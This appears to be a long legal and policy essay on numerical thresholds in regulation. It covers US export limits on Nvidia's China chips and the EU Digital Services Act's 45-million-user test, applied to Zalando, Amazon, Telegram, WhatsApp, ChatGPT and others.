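Chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia soon used this limit too, making the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version of its top gaming card, for the Chinese market.

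### The H20 and what it gave up

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China was the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the lower tier's threshold of 2,400. Its area is about the same as the H100's, roughly 814 mm², so its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. It therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification.

Nvidia had little room to raise the chip's performance. To exceed a TPP of 2,400 and stay out of the lower tier, a chip needs a density below 1.6, which means an area of more than 1,500 mm². That is nearly twice what manufacturers can normally print as a single piece. At a TPP of 2,368, the density must be below 3.2, which still requires more than 740 mm². At the H100's density, about 120 mm² would have been enough, so Nvidia had to use roughly six times as much silicon as the performance required.

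Buyers gave up much more performance with the H20 than with the H800. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed, so a training run that takes 60 days on a cluster of H100s would take about 400 days on the same number of H20s, if computing speed is the bottleneck.

But the rule didn't limit memory speed and no longer limited transfer speed between chips. Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full transfer speed of 900 GB/s, and faster memory than the H100's. This makes the H20 quite good at running trained models. To generate each token of an answer, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. The H20 reads 70 gigabytes of parameters in about 17.5 milliseconds, and the H100 in about 21. The H100 regains its advantage when it serves many users at once, because it can then use the same parameters for many answers.

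The second rule was much harder to meet, but Nvidia could still improve any chip features it didn't measure. Those improvements became more important once developers began letting models reason for longer.

### Officials' complaints and Nvidia's reply

The bureau described the density measure as a way to prevent "technical workarounds". Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the 2023 rule as an attempt to stop companies from selling chips designed to fall just below the earlier limits. In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to fit the limits and China could still use it for AI, she would impose export controls on it the next day.

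Nvidia replied that it was following the government's clear guidelines and working with officials to offer compliant products. It had defended the A800 in the same way, adding that customers couldn't reprogram the chip to exceed the limit. That mattered because the 2022 rule also covered chips "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s.

I think Nvidia was right about the law. Companies may sell chips that fall below a published limit, and the bureau had set the limits itself. Raimondo's complaint was, in effect, that the limits didn't capture what worried the government. She was asking companies to respect the purpose of a numerical rule while their competitors could still sell anything below the limit.

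The government also couldn't respond immediately to new chips. The A800 was available for about a year and the H800 for about seven months before the 2023 rule stopped them. The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, about 17 months after that rule took effect. To revise the first rule, the bureau reviewed 43 public comments on 78 topics and consulted technical advisers from industry. It was reluctant to give companies long notice of new controls, partly because Chinese buyers could use the time to stockpile. A new limit also doesn't affect chips that customers already have.

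### From a licence for the H20 to sales of the H200

In April 2025, the government notified Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory speed, transfer speed or a combination of the two. These were the features Nvidia had preserved in the H20. Notifying the company was faster than rewriting the general limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). By July, it had received assurances that it would get licences.

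In December 2025, President Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing speed. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped controlled sales would slow China's efforts to build its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newest designs out of reach.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this decision into a rule in January 2026. The H200 still needs a licence, but the bureau now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. This reverses the 2022 design, because a chip must be below both limits to qualify for this review, and reducing only one specification isn't enough.

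The January rule also makes it hard to export another chip made specially for China. A chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before export. A company's shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, so a chip with no American customers can't be exported there under this policy.

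### The position in late 2026

By May 2026, the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Reuters reports that licensing data released by a congressional committee in November shows approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. But China also restricts imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

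On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s or other licensed chips of the same generation to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that the H20 and H200 could still be licensed for vetted Chinese companies, while the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred.

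Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 applies another numerical threshold to this remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the data centre receiving them will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total.

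That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, so a provider can't stay below the limit just by spreading one large cluster over several buildings. The provider could keep the sites separate, but then a customer couldn't easily use them together to train one large model.

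On 30 November, Nvidia announced it would apply the new rule worldwide and require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where its chips are. It also said it trusted the authorities to decide which chips, and how many, could go to restricted countries, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026).

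## Zalando, Amazon and Telegram: counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act decides which online services get its strictest rules based only on how many people use them. Usually only the company that runs a service has the records needed to check this number, whereas anyone can look up a chip's specifications and compare them with an export limit.

The Act calls these services very large online platforms and very large online search engines. Their providers must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, pay for independent audits, and publish a searchable archive of their advertisements. They must also share data with researchers, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, and pay the European Commission an annual fee for supervising them. Fines for breaking the Act can be large. The Commission's list of designated services records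 a €550 million fine for the marketplace AliExpress in July 2026.

### What Articles 24 and 33 require

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. This includes social networks and marketplaces where outside sellers list goods. Under Article 33, the Commission must designate any platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about 10% of the population.

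This threshold alone decides whether a service is designated, so a company above it can't avoid designation by arguing that its service poses little risk. The Commission also cannot designate a service with 40 million recipients, even if it is dangerous.

The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company of its decision, so a service that passes 45 million users has none of them before then. The class had 28 services by the end of August 2026, when the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

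Article 24 makes the provider do the counting. Every six months it must publish its average number of monthly recipients over the past six months:

$$A = \frac{M_1 + M_2 + \dots + M_6}{6}$$

Here M₁ to M₆ are the numbers of different people who used the service in each of the six months. A shop with 40 million recipients in each of five months and 60 million in December has an average of 43.3 million, so the busy December doesn't put it in the class.

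A service takes longer to lose its designation than to gain it, because the Commission is required to end a designation only once the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. This keeps a service near the threshold from moving in and out every six months, and prevents a company from escaping designation by holding its numbers down for one reporting period.

### Who counts as a recipient

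A person is an active recipient of a platform if they see something it hosts or ask it to host something. They don't need to have an account, click, comment or buy anything. An active recipient of a search engine is someone who enters a query and sees the results.

Counting people who only look at a platform fits the Act's purpose. Its preamble, which the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) quotes, ties the special risks of large platforms to their reach. A false health claim, for example, can harm someone who reads it without clicking on anything.

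Under the preamble, providers should also count each person once where possible, even if that person uses both the website and the app. They may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. The qualifier "where possible" can determine whether a site exceeds the threshold. If 40 million people visit a site without logging in, and 10 million of them use both a phone and a laptop, a site that can't match the devices counts 50 million recipients and is above the threshold. If the site required everyone to log in, it would count 40 million and be below it.

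The Commission doesn't have to accept the published figure. It can ask the provider to update the figure and explain the calculation, and it can rely on any other information available to it. In December 2023 it designated Pornhub, whose owner, Aylo, had published a figure of 33 million users. Aylo is contesting the designation in court.

Article 33 also lets the Commission set a binding counting method by delegated act, but doesn't require it to. As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have adopted one for designation, so providers choose their own methods. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that their figures aren't necessarily comparable. One difficulty with setting a common method is that it would have to work for a social network, a map and a clothes shop. In a case about supervisory fees, the Commission also told the court that a very detailed method would need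 updating from year to year.

### Zalando's two numbers

Zalando, a Berlin fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets other companies sell on its site through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme counts as an online platform, because it is the only part of the site where Zalando stores information provided by others.

In early 2023 Zalando published two figures, one for the whole site and one for the Partner Programme. It had measured the first, about 83.3 million people a month. It worked out the second from the programme's 37% share of sales, as Pinsent Masons (2025) explains:

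$$0.37 \times 83.3 \text{ million} \approx 30.8 \text{ million}$$

The Commission used the larger figure and designated Zalando's site in April 2023. Zalando sued, and the General Court dismissed the case in September 2025 (T-348/23).

Zalando first argued that even the Partner Programme wasn't a platform. It checked its partners' photographs and product descriptions and often changed them, so in its view it was publishing its own information. The General Court replied that the material still came at least partly from the sellers. In 2011 the Court of Justice had ruled, under an older directive, that a company can lose its status as an intermediary if it plays an active role in what its users post. The General Court decided that this ruling doesn't determine who is an intermediary under the Digital Services Act, so a marketplace can't avoid being classed as a platform by editing its sellers'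 listings.

The dispute over the count was about what "exposed" means. A person is exposed to a seller's information by seeing the name or photograph of a product, so the value of what people buy is the wrong measure. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, it appeared on a single page with the same text and pictures, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation of its eponymous platform* (2025), Zalando couldn't tell which of the 83 million users had seen partners' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed.

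A rough calculation suggests that 30.8 million was much too low. Suppose that 37% of the product pages people open contain a partner's information, and that somebody opens k pages in a month, chosen independently. The chance that they see at least one of the partner's pages is:

$$1 - 0.63^k$$

This gives Zalando's figure if everybody opens exactly one page. If everybody opens two, about 50 million people are exposed, which is above the threshold of 45 million, and with three it is 62 million. Real shoppers don't choose pages at random, and someone who only buys one brand may never see a partner's product, so 83 million is probably too high. But the true number could easily have been above the threshold.

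Zalando also argued that the law was too vague because nobody had specified how to count users. The court answered that the definition has to fit many kinds of service and that some uncertainty is unavoidable, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). Without an official method, each provider has to choose a reliable one that doesn't underestimate its audience.

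Zalando's chief executive, Robert Gentz, had also complained that the Commission counted Zalando's visitors but other companies' users, as Pinsent Masons reports. The court answered such complaints by saying that if other providers count badly, that is a failure to comply with the Act, not a flaw in it. This is a bit hard on Zalando, because a rule that each company interprets for itself can treat two similar companies differently even if both act in good faith, and the Commission had the power to prevent this.

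### Who bears the doubt

Under the Digital Services Act, a company that can't tell which of its users should count has to count them all. The AI Act is more lenient about uncertainty, allowing a 30% margin in estimates of training compute.

A decent argument for the stricter approach is that Zalando designed the site and has the records, so it can find out who saw what much more easily than the Commission can. If doubt favoured the company, the easiest way to stay below 45 million users would be to keep poor records.

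The ruling doesn't stop a company from counting only the people who were exposed to content from its partners. The court accepted that Zalando could have done so if it had a reliable way to identify them. To get below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38.3 million of its visitors (46%) saw nothing from a partner in an average month.

Mixed services therefore have a reason to keep better logs, and possibly to redesign their sites. A retailer could put partners' goods in a separate section and count only the people who open it. Doing so because of the limit would be threshold-aware engineering. The separation would have to be thorough, because showing a partner's product in the search results or on the home page probably counts as exposure too. It would also reduce sales, since shoppers like to see all the products together. Zalando doesn't appear to have tried it.

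Slaughter and May expect other mixed services to reconsider how they count users, such as a streaming service that offers licensed music alongside recordings that users upload. This could be bad for privacy. The Act doesn't require companies to track individuals, but a mixed service that wants a lower count may have to record what each visitor looked at.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice in November 2025 (C-724/25 P) on six grounds. Among other things, it argues that the General Court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). In the appeal, quoted by Retail Insight Network, Zalando also warns that the court's broad idea of third-party content could bring in almost every online service, from media to supermarkets.

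The burden of proof looks like the more promising ground for Zalando. The Court of Justice can decide, as a question of law and without recounting users, whether the Commission must show that 45 million people were exposed or may presume it until the company shows otherwise. Winning on this point might not free Zalando from designation for long, since the Commission could make a new decision based on a better estimate.

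### The fee cases and the missing method

A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court ruled on the counting method again, in cases Meta and TikTok brought over their 2023 supervisory fees. The fee must be proportionate to the service's number of recipients, so even a company far above the 45 million threshold has a reason to report a low count.

To set the fees, the Commission used the same method to estimate every service's audience, with data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached a description of the method to each fee decision. It did not use the companies' own figures because it thought their methods differed too much for the figures to be compared, and because some companies had claimed confidentiality.

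In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court held that the Commission may use a common method to count recipients and may rely on outside data without giving priority to the company's own figure. But the court annulled the fee decisions on procedural grounds. A general method for counting recipients is an essential part of the fee, so the Commission had to set it out in a delegated act, which requires it to consult national experts and gives the European Parliament and the Council a chance to object. The court left the decisions in force temporarily so that the Commission wouldn't have to refund the money at once.

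The judgment also matters for designation under Article 33, because the court held that "active recipient" means the same thing throughout the Act. The rules on fees and on designation also list the same three sources of information, so the Commission can presumably use outside data to designate a company that reports a suspiciously low number.

This is consistent with the Zalando judgment, though the combination is a little uncomfortable for companies. The Commission can designate a service without any official method, but it must use a delegated act to set a general one, so it may find it easier to judge each service separately. The court also didn't decide whether the outside data were accurate. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, argue that it sidestepped the companies' main complaints.

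After the ruling, a Commission spokesperson called the problem purely formal and said the Commission had 12 months to adopt a delegated act, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. In November 2025 the Commission appealed both judgments instead (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*). The 12 months run from the day the judgment becomes final, so the appeals have postponed the deadline.

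### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon had itself published a figure above 45 million users for its European store, so it couldn't dispute the count as Zalando did. The European Commission now lists the store at 181.3 million. Amazon argued instead that the threshold was unlawful, at least for marketplaces, because it breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The General Court rejected the whole argument in November 2025 (T-367/23).

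The Commission argued that Amazon's challenge to the law was inadmissible. A company can challenge a general law in a case about an individual decision only if the law is the basis of that decision or has a direct legal connection with it. The Commission said Amazon was really challenging the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which were not the basis of the designation. The judges allowed the challenge because the designation applied the threshold in Article 33, and that threshold triggered the duties.

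Amazon's main claim concerned the freedom to conduct a business. The court agreed that the duties restrict this freedom, since they can be costly and may force a company to reorganize. But EU lawmakers have wide discretion on complex economic and social questions, so the court would strike down the threshold only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". This test decided much of the case, because the court only had to find that 45 million users wasn't an obviously bad measure of risk.

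Amazon argued that marketplaces create no systemic risk because a problem at one online shop doesn't spread to the next, whereas one bank's failure can bring down other banks. The court answered that the Act uses "systemic" for risks to society as a whole, so it doesn't matter whether the shops are connected.

Amazon also argued that the reviews and advertisements on its site are mostly about products, and so hardly threaten elections or public health. The court pointed to Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content. Amazon wouldn't need these rules if nobody could post such content, but the rules don't show how often anyone does. The court's argument was stronger on illegal and dangerous goods, because Amazon accepted that sellers could offer them on marketplaces and did not dispute that its own marketplace contained illegal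 content.

Amazon argued that the EU could have chosen a less burdensome design, which is the argument most relevant to other laws. It suggested assessing each platform's actual effect, or using a rebuttable presumption as the Digital Markets Act does, and said the extra work would be manageable because only a few platforms are this large. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law and rejected them as slower, more expensive and less certain. Amazon didn't dispute the extra time and cost, and the court held that the alternatives would have delayed the duties and used up resources the Commission needed to enforce them.

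Amazon then made several comparisons to show that the threshold treated it unequally:

- **Social networks.** Amazon said they create risks that marketplaces don't, so the law shouldn't treat them alike. The court had already found that large marketplaces can create many of the same risks.
- **Small marketplaces.** Amazon claimed that counterfeit and dangerous goods are more common there. The court replied that even if large marketplaces have checked their sellers well so far, they could expose far more people to illegal content in future.
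- **Platforms in one country.** Amazon noted that a platform can reach most of a country's people and still be far below 45 million. The court said that such a platform is less likely to create a risk for the EU as a whole.
- **Ordinary online retailers.** They also sell to millions of people but aren't in the class. The court said that a retailer publishes its own information, while a platform spreads material from outsiders, often without knowing what it contains, and has some protection from liability for it.

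The reasoning about small marketplaces means that a company can't avoid designation as a very large platform by having a good safety record, because designation depends on how many people a failure could reach.

Amazon's best argument is about single countries. A platform that everyone in Poland used would have fewer than 40 million recipients, so the Commission couldn't designate it even though it could do serious damage to a Polish election. The court's answer works only if the Act is meant to address risks on a European scale, which is how its preamble explains the 10% figure.

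The other claims failed more quickly. The duties don't take Amazon's property away, so they don't infringe the right to property. Having to offer recommendations without profiling limits how Amazon presents products, but customers can choose whether to use them. The advertising archive reveals some confidential information, but advertising is only about 7% of Amazon's revenue, and the archive doesn't have to show how successful an advertisement was. Amazon and the trade association supporting it gave no estimate of the cost of changing their computer systems.

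In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended one of Amazon's duties, publishing an advertising archive, while the company's case was pending. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024, after deciding that the public interest in applying the Act outweighed the harm to Amazon.

Amazon and the Commission have both appealed. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February 2026. The Commission won the case but has appealed against the finding that Amazon could challenge the law in this way at all (C-47/26 P), according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, a company that accepts its user count may have very few arguments left against a designation. The Court of Justice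 doesn't appear to have ruled on any of these appeals by early December 2026.

### Telegram, just below the line

Zalando and Amazon were well above the threshold of 45 million users by the Commission's count. The messaging app Telegram is the best-known service that reported a number just below the threshold, with 41 million EU users in the six months to February 2024. If the true figure had been 10% higher, Telegram would have exceeded the threshold.

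The Commission confirmed in May 2024 that it was in touch with Telegram (Cyprus Mail, *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech*, 2024). heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram* cites a Bloomberg story in which unnamed people said that EU officials doubted Telegram's user figure and were discussing with the company which parts of the app to count. That August, Telegram stopped giving a number and said only that it had "significantly fewer" than 45 million recipients.

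The doubts about Telegram's figure come from anonymous sources, and the Commission has not published a competing estimate, so none of this shows that Telegram misreported anything. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have designated Telegram. It may have checked the figure and found it sound, or it may have been unable to prove it wrong.

An honest count could also vary a lot depending on what it covers. Telegram combines private chats with public channels, where one person can broadcast to any number of followers. Somebody who reads a public channel should count, but somebody who uses Telegram only to write to relatives shouldn't, because private messages to a few people aren't spread to the public.

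Under the Zalando judgment, the Commission could count everyone if Telegram could not separate the two groups. But Telegram's servers deliver the channel posts, so the company can probably tell who received them. Outside data would be less useful here than for a shop, because an analytics firm can estimate how many people open an app more easily than it can see what they read inside it.

### WhatsApp, where only one feature counts

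WhatsApp also combines private messaging with a way to broadcast to a wide audience, and the Commission did designate it, in January 2026. The broadcasting feature, Channels, had reached 45 million EU users, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026). The new duties don't apply to private messaging, according to MLex's *WhatsApp designated as very large online platform under EU digital service law* (2026).

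The same legal test applied to WhatsApp and Zalando, but the layout of each product largely determined which users were counted. WhatsApp could count the users of Channels separately because people open them in a different part of the app from their chats. Zalando showed its own products and its partners' together, so it had no separate count of the people who saw its partners' products.

WhatsApp's designation also shows that a company can gain time even when it reports its user numbers openly. WhatsApp reported about 46.8 million users of Channels in February 2025, but the Commission took nearly a year to designate it, and the duties started four months after that. The Commission had designated Amazon's store less than ten weeks after Amazon published its figure.

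### Stripchat's release

The Commission designated Stripchat, a live-streaming pornography site, in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025, because its user count had been below 45 million for a year. That year must have begun by May 2024, about five months after the designation and within weeks of the extra duties taking effect.

There is no public evidence that Stripchat reduced its count on purpose, though the timing might look suspicious. It could have lost visitors or found a better way to remove duplicates and bots. Its owner, Technius, was already contesting the designation openly in court.

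The Commission released Stripchat from its designation without regard to whether the site had become safer. On the same day, it opened an investigation into Stripchat and three other pornography sites over the protection of children.

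## ChatGPT: designated as a search engine in August 2026

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Zalando and the Commission had argued about how many people to count, but ChatGPT's numbers were not in dispute because OpenAI itself had published a figure far above the 45 million threshold. Before the designation, it was unclear whether a service that writes its own answers was a search engine, a platform or neither.

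### Ten months from the number to the decision

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024 and publishes how many people in the EU use it. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
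|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

ChatGPT's count for March 2025 is about the same as the last one Telegram published. But ChatGPT's count nearly tripled in the next six months, so there is no sign that OpenAI was keeping it low.

The Commission was already assessing the figure of 120.4 million in October 2025, according to *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025). It hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission had still not decided when OpenAI published the figure of 159.1 million in late April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital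 law*).

The decision took about ten months, compared with less than ten weeks for Amazon's store. OpenAI then had four months to comply, until around the new year. The extra duties will therefore start to apply about 14 months after it first reported a number above the threshold. The legal question may not explain the whole delay, since WhatsApp's designation took even longer without raising one.

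### The case for "search engine"

Article 3(j) of the Digital Services Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and returns results "in any format".

Supporters of the designation relied heavily on the last phrase. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points out that Article 3(j) doesn't require links. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that when ChatGPT looks something up on the web, it does the same job as Google and only presents the result differently. They also cite the preamble to the AI Act, which says that AI systems may be used to provide online search engines and gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer. A preamble isn't binding, and this one belongs to a different law, but it is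 probably the closest EU lawmakers have come to saying whether a chatbot can be a search engine.

One objection is that ChatGPT can't search all websites, because some of them block it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the words "in principle" allow for this. Even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

OpenAI had also more or less conceded that ChatGPT was a search engine. Its transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). OpenAI had published user figures for what it calls "our online search features", so it would have struggled to argue that those features weren't search.

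ChatGPT is harder to classify when it answers from memory. Lorente and Gardhouse think this is still search, because the model's parameters contain knowledge from much of the web, and recalling a fact from them is somewhat like looking it up in an index. This argument is much weaker, because Article 3(j) is about searches of websites, and a model that answers from its parameters doesn't consult any. The same reasoning would make an encyclopedia a search engine if its editors had read most of the web.

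### The cases for "platform" and for neither

ChatGPT's answers don't fit the definition of a platform well, because they come from the model and not from users. Users write the prompts, but OpenAI doesn't show these to the public.

The best argument for classifying ChatGPT as a platform is based on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files and can publish for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT is therefore part search engine and part platform. But the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown, so the Commission had no figure to compare with the threshold.

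The platform label might also have helped OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload, so calling a chatbot a platform would have implied that its output was someone else's content. The label would not have had that implication if the Commission had treated only custom GPTs as a platform, just as it designated only WhatsApp's Channels.

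Joan Barata, a legal scholar whom Jahangir interviewed, doubted that the Act covered ChatGPT at all. ChatGPT didn't seem to Barata to be any of the three kinds of intermediary service the Act recognizes: those that transmit data, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it for users.

Google Search doesn't clearly belong to any of the three kinds of intermediary service either. The Act calls search engines intermediary services without specifying which kind, and the Commission designated Google Search and Bing in 2023. A court is unlikely to accept an argument that would also exempt them from designation.

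Barata also objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are search, and that helping people search is different from delivering a finished answer, even one based on a search. This is a better objection, but Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in their results, so by that reasoning part of Google Search wouldn't count as search either.

### The "hybrid service"

The European Commission has given very little reasoning in public. Its press release, available in full in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". The Commission concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

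"Hybrid" here seems to mean a chatbot that also searches. Lorente and Gardhouse use the same word for a mixture of search engine and platform, which the Commission did not adopt.

Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* reads the decision as a functional test, based on what a service does rather than what its owner calls it. The European Commission had taken a similar approach in December 2025, when it fined X and had to decide who counted as the platform's provider. But the Commission hadn't published the ChatGPT decision by 6 November 2026, so outsiders couldn't check how it dealt with the objections or exactly which parts of ChatGPT it meant to include.

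### What the count leaves out

OpenAI's figures count only people who use ChatGPT to search, a spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, according to PYMNTS. Someone who writes code with ChatGPT all month but never triggers a search isn't counted.

Vermeulen and Lemoine call the search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. It may be a large slice. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of prompts. If every prompt had that chance independently, the share of people who triggered at least one search after k prompts would be:

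$$1 - 0.54^k$$

This share is 84% after three prompts and 95% after five. The true share is lower, because some people mostly ask for things that don't need a search. Still, the count probably leaves out far more conversations than people, because a person who searches once and then chats for 50 hours counts the same as one who only searches.

Lorente and Gardhouse would count every user, because ChatGPT itself decides when to search. The Zalando judgment would support this if OpenAI couldn't tell who had received search results, but OpenAI presumably can, since it has to handle each search. Counting every user instead of only those who receive search results made no difference to this designation. It would matter for an assistant with 60 million users, of whom 40 million search, because the threshold is 45 million. The choice of method could also affect the supervisory fee.

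### The parts of ChatGPT that do not search

If the designation covers only search, then in Stan's example it covers asking ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, but may not cover discussing with it whom to vote for. This boundary is odd if the aim is to protect elections, since the discussion could easily influence a voter more than the list of candidates.

Two arguments support a wider reading. First, OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one of these. In its press release, the Commission also claims investigative powers over "any related system". Second, even if chat is not a related system, the same model produces both chat and search answers, so the Commission can't examine the search answers properly without looking at how OpenAI trained and adjusted the model.

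Snapchat is a precedent for designating only part of a service. The Commission designated its social network but not its messaging, and it later excluded messaging when it designated WhatsApp too. But Snapchat's private messages pass between people in a separate part of the app, while ChatGPT can search for one reply and not for the next in the same conversation. It would be hard to assess the risks of only the replies that use search.

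The boundary matters most for mental health and for children, both of which are on the Commission's list of risks. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT may never trigger a search. The AI Act would still apply to the underlying model, but the law professor Natali Helberger told Jahangir that it gives outside researchers no right to data. Helberger wondered whether the right to data under the Digital Services Act might even extend to training data or model weights.

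The designation also leaves unclear which advertisements OpenAI must archive. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026, and a designated service must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) assumes that this duty covers sponsored placements inside answers. On the narrowest reading of the designation, OpenAI could leave out placements that appeared in conversations without a search.

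### How an assistant could stay outside

There is no public evidence that any company has designed an AI assistant, or chosen how to report its numbers, to avoid this designation, and OpenAI published its numbers. The analysis below covers what the rules seem to allow.

A provider could lower its user count by making search a separate feature. If an assistant with 100 million monthly users in the EU decides when to search, nearly all of them may count. If search is instead a button that only 40% of users press in a given month, the count is 40 million, which is below the threshold. However, the assistant's default answers would be more out of date than its competitors'.

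An assistant that searched only the archives of a few hundred licensed publishers would arguably not search "in principle, all websites", whereas ChatGPT can search the whole web except for sites that opt out.

A company that believes its assistant isn't a search engine or a platform has no reason to publish a user count. The Commission can ask for one, but it first has to suspect that the company is wrong. Outside data would help only a little, as with Telegram.

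**Building the assistant into a designated service** avoids a separate designation but probably not the duties. The Commission told Jahangir that a language model could be covered if it was part of a designated service, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, the assistant built into X, under X's designation. A company that wanted fewer duties would do better to offer its assistant as a separate app without search.

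People can also use ChatGPT through Apple's Siri. The Act counts people who see results on the search engine's own interface, so a developer could argue that people who see them on another company's interface are not its users. If a phone maker, a bank and a car company each supplied the same assistant to 20 million different people, it would reach 60 million people, but no single product would reach the 45 million threshold.

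Some companies have a reason to want the search-engine label. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that a July 2026 decision under the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with rivals, and that chatbots with search functions can qualify if they meet that law's definition of a search engine. A developer that requested this data would find it harder to argue to the Commission that its assistant isn't a search engine.

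### Reddit and Roblox, nearer the line

The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day. According to Search Engine Journal, Roblox estimated 46.6 million monthly users, while Reddit gave 57.2 million as an upper limit. To fall below the threshold, Roblox would have to lose only about 3.5% of its reported users, Reddit about 21%, and ChatGPT 76% of its latest count.

If slightly more than 3.4% of the people in Roblox's estimate were duplicates, its true figure would be below 45 million. But discovering this later probably wouldn't undo the designation. In October 2026 the General Court upheld Stripchat's 2023 designation, even though revised figures were below the threshold, because the Commission could rely on the information it had at the time (PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*). To lose the designation, Roblox would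 have to stay below 45 million for a full year.

It was also slightly unclear what type of service Roblox is, because many people would call it a game. The Commission treated it as a platform because its users create and publish the games that others play. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* agrees that the word "game" should matter less than a service's social functions.

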